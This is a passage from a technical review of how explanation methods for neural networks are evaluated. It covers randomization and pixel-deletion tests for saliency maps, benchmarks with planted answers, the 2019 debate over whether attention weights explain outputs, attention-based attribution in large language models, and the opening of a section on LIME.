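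None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only for a yes-or-no answer, never to rank the methods that pass. An explainer can be rejected for a given task if it produces the same map for a trained network and for one whose behaviour has really changed. Such a map can't support a claim about what the network learned from that task, even if it happens to highlight the right pixels. Passing the test is necessary, but it doesn't show that an explainer works, because noise also passes.

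*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one randomization test and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that largely ignores the model's weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes a newer version of the test that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the saliency maps more stable.

There is less agreement on how to interpret a failed test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that an LRP variant called SplitLRP gave almost identical maps before and after a network's last three layers were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. By the original reasoning, SplitLRP clearly fails the test. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, the similarity could partly reflect the layers that stayed intact. The correlation alone is not enough to decide between these interpretations.

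### Deleting pixels or keeping them

ROAR's most surprising result was that deleting the pixels an explainer ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this result for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets, with 90% of the pixels deleted. They trace much of the effect to pixels with negative scores.

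Suppose a photograph shows a kite, the bird of prey, and its wing looks like a kite's but even more like a hawk's. An explainer may then give the wing a negative score for "kite", because the wing draws the model towards "hawk". ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the wing remains. With the better evidence gone, the new network learns to recognize kites by their wings and its accuracy stays high, which ROAR counts against the explainer.

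A feature can even raise the raw score for the right class and still get a negative score from an explainer. Classifiers usually convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the right class is "kite", the only other class is "hawk", and their raw scores start equal, each has a probability of 50%. A feature that adds 1 to the raw score for "kite" and 2 to the raw score for "hawk" lowers the probability of "kite" to 27%. An explainer applied to the probability would be right to give that feature a negative score.

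One remedy is to ignore the signs, as Hooker and colleagues did by squaring the scores. In Cai and colleagues' illustration with Integrated Gradients, deleting pixels by the absolute value of their scores brought accuracy 6% below that of random deletion. Redundancy is still a problem, because a new network can switch to regions that the original ignored.

Cai and colleagues prefer a remedy that Hooker and colleagues had also mentioned, which is to keep the top-ranked pixels, delete the rest and retrain. They call this KEAR (keep and retrain). In this test, high accuracy indicates a good explainer. ROAR in effect requires an explainer to find everything in the image that could help with the task, while KEAR only requires the explainer's top-ranked pixels to be useful.

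This reversed the result for Integrated Gradients. Under ROAR, it did worse than random deletion on all three datasets and ranked anywhere from first to last among the three explainers. Under KEAR, it ranked first on all three datasets. In the same illustration, a network retrained on the top tenth of the pixels was over 20% more accurate than one retrained on the tenth that ROAR leaves.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues also tested two shortcuts. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the original network and adjusts it on a fifth of the training images. KAFT-C adjusts only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the images, and runs about 100 times as fast as KEAR when it also uses a tenth of the training rounds. KAFT-C leaves most of the original network unchanged, which also partly addresses the complaint that retraining tests a different network from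 the one the map describes.

Their summary score is the area between two accuracy curves, one from KAFT-C and one from a version that deletes the pixels with the largest scores. A good explainer produces a large area. The last two rows of the table are for ImageNet. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds SmoothGrad's noise.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
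|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | – | 72.5 | – | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | – | 20.0 | – | – |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | – | 21.7 | – | – |
| ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does better on the new test, but the plain gradient still does badly, with a gap that is close to zero or negative everywhere except on the digits. Integrated Gradients also fails on SwinT, a transformer (a newer network design), where its curves are almost indistinguishable from random choice. Cai and colleagues suggest that the score may have levelled off for most of the fade from black to the full image, or that the effects of different pixels may cancel. For example, if the score is (x₁ − x₂)² and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the score stays at 0 and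 neither input gets any credit, although changing either one alone would change the score. Adding noise breaks this symmetry, which may be why the smoothed version still does well.

Cai and colleagues think theory favours Integrated Gradients, and they cite the agreement between their small-scale rankings and that theory as support for their tests. This is a weak argument, since explainers are tested to find out whether such theories hold in practice. The SwinT result is more reassuring, because it went against the theory and they still reported it.

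Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different weakness in ROAR. Blurring a finished map without using the model, the image or the label can't add information about the model. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If ROAR measured that information, blurring could never improve a map's score.

Saliency maps can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and its label is the value of pixel 1. Depending on the model, some maps rank pixel 1 higher and others rank pixel 2 higher. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixel, so the label survives when pixel 2 ranks higher. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that always ranks pixel 1 slightly higher, ROAR always deletes the label and the score improves, although the fixed map contains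 nothing about the model. The fixed map scores better by luck and would do worse if the label were the value of pixel 2, so the example proves only that such an improvement is possible.

The experiments suggest that this happens routinely. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to nine kinds of map on three datasets, at three levels of deletion. Under ROAR, one filter improved the average score in 74 of the 81 comparisons and the other in 76. Under ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the deleted region from revealing the label, the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small.

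They attribute the effect to clumping of the deleted pixels. On photographs of birds, they deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither deletion method uses a model. Clumping probably accounts for part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad held in the original ROAR study, since both tend to delete whole objects.

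The information argument is incomplete, because losing information about the model doesn't always make an explanation worse. Averaging neighbouring pixels discards information but can also cancel noise, which makes the ranking more accurate. Some of the blurred maps may therefore have scored better because they were more accurate, but noise reduction can't explain a better score for a randomly placed rectangle.

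### Planted answers in images

A test needs neither random weights nor deleted pixels if the experimenter plants the answer in the image. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated small images with T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background and trained networks to solve four kinds of problem. In one of the two hardest, the shapes could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In the other, the label depended on a combination of both shapes. They tested 16 explainers on three types of network and found no best method. On smooth, cloudy backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the explainers in these two problems. They advise some caution about the problem with varying positions, because its shapes stood out unusually strongly.

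Researchers dispute why cloudy backgrounds cause trouble because they disagree about what an explanation should show. Suppose pixel A contains the signal plus glare, and pixel B contains only the glare. A good model computes A − B. Pixel B, which is called a suppressor, has no statistical relationship with the label, so *XAI-TRIS* counts any importance assigned to it as an error. But the model uses pixel B, and a faithful explainer should report that. A low score on this benchmark may therefore mean that an explainer describes the model correctly but the data badly.

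*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, avoided this by measuring how the model's score changes when part of an image is removed. Its images show 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To learn how much the beak matters to a network, the researchers render the same bird without a beak and see how far the score falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird causes no distribution shift. The method assumes that each part contributes separately, which need not be true.

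Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explainer and network. They found that the explainers could often identify the important parts of an image but were poor at ranking them by importance. How the explainers compared with each other also changed from one network to another. Hesse and colleagues doubted that any single score could compare explainers properly.

In a well-known success for saliency maps, an LRP map revealed that a classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map highlighted the watermark because the model relied on it or simply because it was conspicuous. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not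 help predict the label. The third had no watermarks.

The networks behaved as expected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, networks from the first set scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. Networks from the second set scored about 0.89 with or without watermarks.

The maps barely reflected this difference. All five explainers gave pixels under a watermark roughly twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. Across all three sets, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in that importance. Between the first two sets, only 2–3% was explained by whether the watermark had been a useful clue.

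Brightness seemed to be a large part of the reason. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The images looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (also called Gradient SHAP) and one version of LRP now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The other two explainers still highlighted the watermark, apparently because of its edges. The results for the first three methods fit the older warning that multiplying by the input makes the image itself appear in the saliency map.

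The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence than they may seem. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on images where watermarks were more common on dogs, so the watermark affected them, and a faithful map might well show it. The first two sets make a cleaner comparison, but even there a network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues tested only one network design with default settings, and they discarded the signs of the scores, the same choice that had made Integrated Gradients fail the randomization test. Importance was consistently higher when the watermark was a clue, so the maps reflect some of what the network learned, but no one could have told from a single map whether the network relied on the watermark.

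### Seventeen explainers and twenty metrics

By 2024, there were so many tests that the choice of test could determine which explainer scored best. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this choice in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explainers and 20 metrics to photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, in 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, network and dataset. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness.

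The table gives five explainers' ranks among the 17 on four of those eleven tests, for images. Pixel flipping deletes pixels in order of importance and measures how the model's output changes, while insertion adds them in the same order. ROAD is the removal test described above, and sufficiency checks whether images with similar explanations get the same label. LRP Attention is a version of LRP for transformers.

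| Explainer | Pixel flipping | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP Attention | 1 | 4 | 1 | 17 |

Guided Backpropagation ranks second on one removal test and last on another. Both rankings pool results from the same networks and images, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap. That makes the contradiction more damaging than one between tasks. The data, published a year after Chaszczewicz described the three-stage pattern, support its third stage.

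The metrics disagreed more about some explainers than others. Klein and colleagues checked how often metrics agreed on an explainer's rank significantly more than chance would predict. They did so in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including gradient times input and DeepLIFT. Each comparison used so few metrics that the check will miss some real agreement, so 27% may be too low.

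Expected Gradients ranked near the top for faithfulness and for stability under small changes to the input, although none of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested it. Rankings carried over fairly well between datasets and networks for the same kind of input, in contrast to the shifting order in *FunnyBirds* and the collapse on SwinT. But they changed a good deal between photographs, scans and shapes. Unlike in the original ROAR study, neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad substantially improved faithfulness.

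*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) had earlier compared seven explainers and also found no overall winner, though Grad-CAM did well on most metrics. Klein and colleagues respond by ranking the explainers on every metric and reporting the average rank and the spread. The average rank can always be used to pick a winner, but it doesn't show which metrics should count. LATEC also compares explainers only with one another, so the best of the 17 could still be unfaithful.

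Medical researchers have nonetheless begun to use this approach. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) averages ranks in the same way and treats explainers that rank high for both faithfulness and plausibility as clinically preferable. If a cancer model had learned to rely on something irrelevant, an explainer that revealed this would rank lower for plausibility.

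## Attention weights, 2014–2026: whether they explain a model's output

Attention weights are the second of Chaszczewicz's three cases. A model calculates them while producing its output, so they seemed to explain that output without the separate calculation that saliency maps require afterwards. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 to improve machine translation. Researchers soon began drawing the weights as heat maps over the input text and interpreting the darkest words as the reasons for the output. In 2019, several groups tested this interpretation and reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other.

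### A weighted average

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a representation. An attention layer gives each representation hᵢ a score sᵢ, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average c:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

A translation model computes new weights for each word it produces, so it can draw on different parts of the source sentence. A simple text classifier computes one set of weights for the whole text. A weight of 0.6 on "waste" in a film review does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for 60% of the verdict, though it is easy to read it that way.

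However, hᵢ may describe more than word i. Most of the models in the 2019 dispute used a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text forwards and backwards and carries information from one word to the next. When the model applies attention, the representation at "film" may already contain information about the preceding word, "terrible". A large weight on "film" could then reflect the importance of "terrible".

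### Different weights, same output

When Jain and Wallace wrote *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they knew of no formal test of the common view that attention weights explain a model's output, which Wallace had helped to promote. They reasoned that if the weights explain an output faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. They trained BiLSTM models on seven text classification datasets, four question-answering datasets and one inference dataset, SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

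For the first test, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. The last column of the table shows results for a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each class.

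| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

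The correlations were weak for the BiLSTM and much stronger for the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because the BiLSTM mixes information between positions.

They then shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. For one negative film review, which the model scored at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the median change was 0.006. But shuffling changed the output a lot for the hospital notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

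Finally, they searched for the most different weights that would change the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 with both.

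In one of their question-answering examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The search found different weights that changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noticed that in such examples the new weights shifted attention to another occurrence of the correct word, here the other "garden". The difference matters to a reader because only the second sentence is about Sandra, but the model's final layer can produce the same answer from either "garden".

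Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the representation of each "garden", taken alone, would give the right answer a score of 0.9. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) then give the same result:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9

If two tokens both have the value 0.9, any pair of attention weights that adds up to 1 gives a weighted average of 0.9. If the second token's value were 0.2, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the result from 0.83 to 0.27. Different weights can still give the same result when the tokens' values differ. With three tokens worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 0.5, although they have no token in common and their divergence is the maximum. Real representations are long lists of numbers, but a two-class model with a linear final layer reduces each of them to a single value in the same way. An average IMDB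 review has 179 tokens, so a vast number of alternative weightings are possible. A BiLSTM increases the possibilities by spreading the same information over many positions.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but argued that the alternative weights proved little. A model's attention layer computes its weights from the text and is trained with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation of the output, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make it false.

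They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers from the original study. In the simplest, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On two news datasets this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first two rows of the table give the results for the datasets they kept, which include SST, a set of sentences from film reviews.

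| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
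| Separate words, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. But if retraining changes the weights without changing the predictions, that is also a reason not to read much into any one heat map.

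The third test used a diagnostic network that processes each word separately, without context. The network did better with fixed attention weights taken from the BiLSTM than with weights it learned itself. Attention therefore tends to give more weight to words that are informative on their own.

The last test answered their own main objection. They trained a complete adversary model on the whole dataset to match the original model's outputs while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. It minimized

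difference in outputs − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to change. On IMDB this worked very well. With λ at 0.001, the average divergence was 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes notes, a similar divergence lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. So a real model can have very different weights and equally good predictions, at least on some datasets, although Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that searching one text at a time had greatly exaggerated how easy this is.

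They put more emphasis on the bottom row of the table. The adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the diagnostic network, which they took as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but it concerns how the words relate to the labels. It doesn't show that the weights are faithful to the BiLSTM, because the diagnostic network is a different model. ROAR drew the same objection. The adversary doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful either, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, each with weights that describe it correctly.

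### Removing the top-ranked representations

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of any information those inputs carried from other words. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again.

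Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention weights as explanations. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4. In models that weigh whole sentences, removing the top sentence and removing a random one both left the decision unchanged for roughly 84–90% of texts. This is partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

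Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than an order based on gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals for over half of the texts. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because Serrano and Smith computed them with respect to the attention weights, so the gradients estimate the effect of changing the same numbers that the test changes. Their conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to importance still fits the results well.

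### Tasks that need attention

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) attributed the negative results mostly to the choice of task. They argued that when a model classifies a single text, attention acts as a gate that scales each representation up or down, and the model can do without it. They expected attention to matter more when a model compares two texts or translates.

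Training with equal weights lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9% on SNLI and from 63.4% to 32.6% on questions about CNN articles. A German–English translation model's score fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

The fall to 33.9% on SNLI proves that attention carries essential information in the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, but not that the word with the largest weight is the most important one. SNLI has three possible answers, so 33.9% is about what guessing would give. The second sentence influences this model's answer only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal therefore hides that sentence from the model, and no model could do the task without it.

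Jain and Wallace tested SNLI and question answering as well as classification, contrary to this study's complaint, which Chaszczewicz repeats, that the earlier work had covered a single type of task. The correlations between attention weights and other measures of importance were no higher on those two tasks than on classification, and on question answering they were mostly lower. A task can depend heavily on attention even when the weights don't match those measures.

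### Agreement is not correctness

That disagreement counts against attention only if the other measures are right. *Order in the Court* (2021) uses the term "agreement as evaluation" for the assumption that a new explainer is acceptable if its rankings correlate with those of an established one. Without a known correct ranking, this correlation can't measure quality. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that, for transformers, the established methods hardly correlate with one another, so it makes little sense to require attention to correlate with them.

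Rank correlation can also be low when two explanations are practically the same. Suppose two explainers assign almost all the importance to "terrible" in a ten-word review and rank the other nine words, whose scores are all close to zero, in opposite orders. The heat maps would look identical. But of the 45 pairs of words, the rankings agree on the 9 that include "terrible" and disagree on the other 36, so τ is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. High agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are correct either, because two methods can make the same mistake. If a review contains two words and either would be enough for the model's verdict, leave-one-out scores and gradients may both rate the two words as unimportant.

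Jain and Wallace had anticipated some of this. They said that gradients were not ground truth, and they found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Noise from unimportant words should have lowered all of these correlations alike, so their result is evidence that BiLSTM attention measures something different from what gradients measure. It can't establish which of the two is wrong.

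### Meanings of "explanation"

Much of the dispute came from different meanings of "explanation". Jain and Wallace used it to mean identifying the inputs responsible for an output, and they thought that if several sets of words were each enough to produce the output, the model should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that many researchers ask only for a plausible account, and that only a study with people can test whether attention provides one, but neither pair ran such a study.

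Serrano and Smith used a narrower sense of "explain", and Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) introduced another in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured how much information the representations at each attention rank carry about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with the kind of attention used in the original translation work, representations with higher weights carried more information. The pattern was weaker for the kind of attention that transformers use, and it did not hold when the weights were close together. Because a representation can carry information that the final layer ignores, this does not quite test what the model used.

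In December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe, who had led the two opposing papers, gave a joint talk called *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* They agreed that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests, and that attention in this older kind of network can be faithful, depending on the dataset and the model. They also showed how one result can support both sides. If an adversary's outputs drift quickly from the original model's as its attention weights change, the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports using attention as an explanation. But that support is weaker if the drift is small in absolute terms, or if retraining changes the weights just as much, and both are possible.

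### Attention in large language models

Most models of 2019 had one attention layer that mattered. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, stacks many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a Llama model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of weights for a 100-token text. They concluded that attention was no longer very useful for explaining single outputs but was still important for understanding how transformers work in general.

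*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers moved from looking at attention weights to switching attention heads off and measuring the effect. Some heads with large weights turned out to be unnecessary, while some with small weights were essential. The common shortcut of averaging weights over all heads is therefore risky.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, adds up the attention that a part of the input receives from every head, multiplied by a learned coefficient for that head:

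score of a part = Σ (coefficient of head × attention from head)

Suppose one attention head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "the" a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks "the" first, by 0.45 to 0.35. Giving the heads coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 instead puts "21" first, by 0.55 to 0.17. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 texts, delete random parts of each one 32 times, and choose coefficients that fit the scores to the resulting changes in the model's output. They can then explain a new output without deleting anything.

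AT2 consistently predicted the effects of deletions better than averaged attention or gradients did. It matched methods that run at least 32 deletions for every new output, even on Phi-3.5-mini, a model for which averaged attention did badly. Keeping only the passages that AT2 rated highly also improved the model's answers in a test where most of the supplied passages were irrelevant.

Attention weights therefore contain information about which inputs matter, but extracting it requires training on the effects of deleting inputs. AT2's evaluation also used deletions, so it shows that AT2 predicts the effects of deletion, and any flaws in deletion as a measure of importance also apply to the evaluation.

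In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help a model keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve overall in any of the four models. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. The larger Llama model got worse, although that result rests on two runs.

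Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without driving it. Their evidence is limited, since the largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters and they confirmed the shift in attention only over a distance of five tokens. They also state that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but in their own results the models whose attention faded less were more accurate. At 80 tokens, attention had faded by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller Llama model and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and the models picked out the right name in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively. Results from three models of different sizes neither establish a connection nor rule one out.

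### Tests of faithfulness in large language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention and gradients with random choice in seven language models. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

(score with top tokens − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. When they deleted the remaining tokens, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In 2019, critics had used gradients as the standard for judging attention.

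The result can depend heavily on how researchers remove the other tokens. For Llama-3.2 on an inference task, attention's win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted those tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. For Qwen on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rates and trusting an explanation more when the two rates agree.

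They also report that explanations were "anti-faithful", or worse than random, in 18 of the English tests with deletion, nearly a third. But in 16 of those 18, the win rate was between 40% and 50%, which is close to chance.

For three of the models, explanations that matched human judgement were no more likely to be faithful on the inference dataset. People had marked the words that justified each answer, and the overlap between those words and the model's top tokens had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). Win rates based on 50 random sets are noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong one would probably still have been visible.

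Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a fault in another pair of tests, which keep or remove each word with a probability equal to its importance score. An explainer whose scores average 0.5 keeps half the text, while one whose scores average 0.1 keeps a tenth, so the first may do better simply because the model receives more words. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17. Random scores beat attention, 0.132 to 0.052, in the test that rewards keeping the important words.

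After Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every explainer kept the same amount of text, last-layer attention did better than random scores in the test that keeps the important words, by 0.493 to 0.427 in one model and 0.461 to 0.365 in the other. In the test that removes those words, attention and random scores were about equal. Gradient-based methods did not win consistently either. Explainers did better than random scores only when the test kept or removed at least about half of the text.

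### What is settled

Both sides of the 2019 dispute found that very different attention weights can go with the same predictions. A heat map of raw weights therefore can't establish by itself which words were responsible for an output, and it fails as an explanation if explanations must be unique. Whether it gives a plausible account is a question for readers. How well attention weights predict the effect of removing words depends on the model, the heads and the method of removal, and results from AT2 suggest that learned combinations of heads work better for this than raw weights.

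The history fits Chaszczewicz's three stages fairly well, but much of the contradiction in the third stage came from differences in definitions and tasks. The opposing authors had largely resolved it by the end of 2023, a few months after Chaszczewicz described the debate as ongoing. The gap of 44 percentage points for Llama-3.2 is harder to explain by such differences, because the model, task and explanation were all the same.

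## LIME and SHAP, 2016–2026: instability, disagreement and an impossibility theorem

LIME and SHAP are not among Chaszczewicz's three cases, so they are a test of whether the three stages occur elsewhere. A saliency map usually requires gradients, and attention weights exist only in models with an attention layer. LIME and SHAP, in their general form, only require running the model on altered inputs, so they work on an image classifier, a lending model or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined). Researchers at the University of Washington introduced LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017.

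### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near one input with a model simple enough to read. To explain why a classifier labels a review negative, it makes thousands of copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's weights, one per word, are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

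Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote this as a search for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ lists the parts that the copy keeps. L measures how badly g approximates f. The weight πₓ shrinks as the distance D grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words or patches in the explanation.

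Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. Greying out patches of an image can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input x, no linear model will approximate it well there.

Their tests went further than the visual comparisons common for saliency maps at the time. The researchers trained classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew the correct list of words, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. Because the list describes the model and not just the data, it avoids the usual ambiguity of planted ground truth. But the classifiers were decision trees and logistic regressions, which people can read without LIME.

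They also ran three studies with people. In the first, online workers compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier with the better test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) relied on irrelevant features of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. On new web pages it was right 57.3% of the time, against 69.0% for the other. Most workers who saw explanations for both picked the one that did better on the web pages. A cruder explainer also helped, though LIME helped more. In the second study, workers improved the classifier that did worse on the web pages by deleting irrelevant words from its vocabulary. Three people worked on each version in turn, for just under 11 minutes in total.

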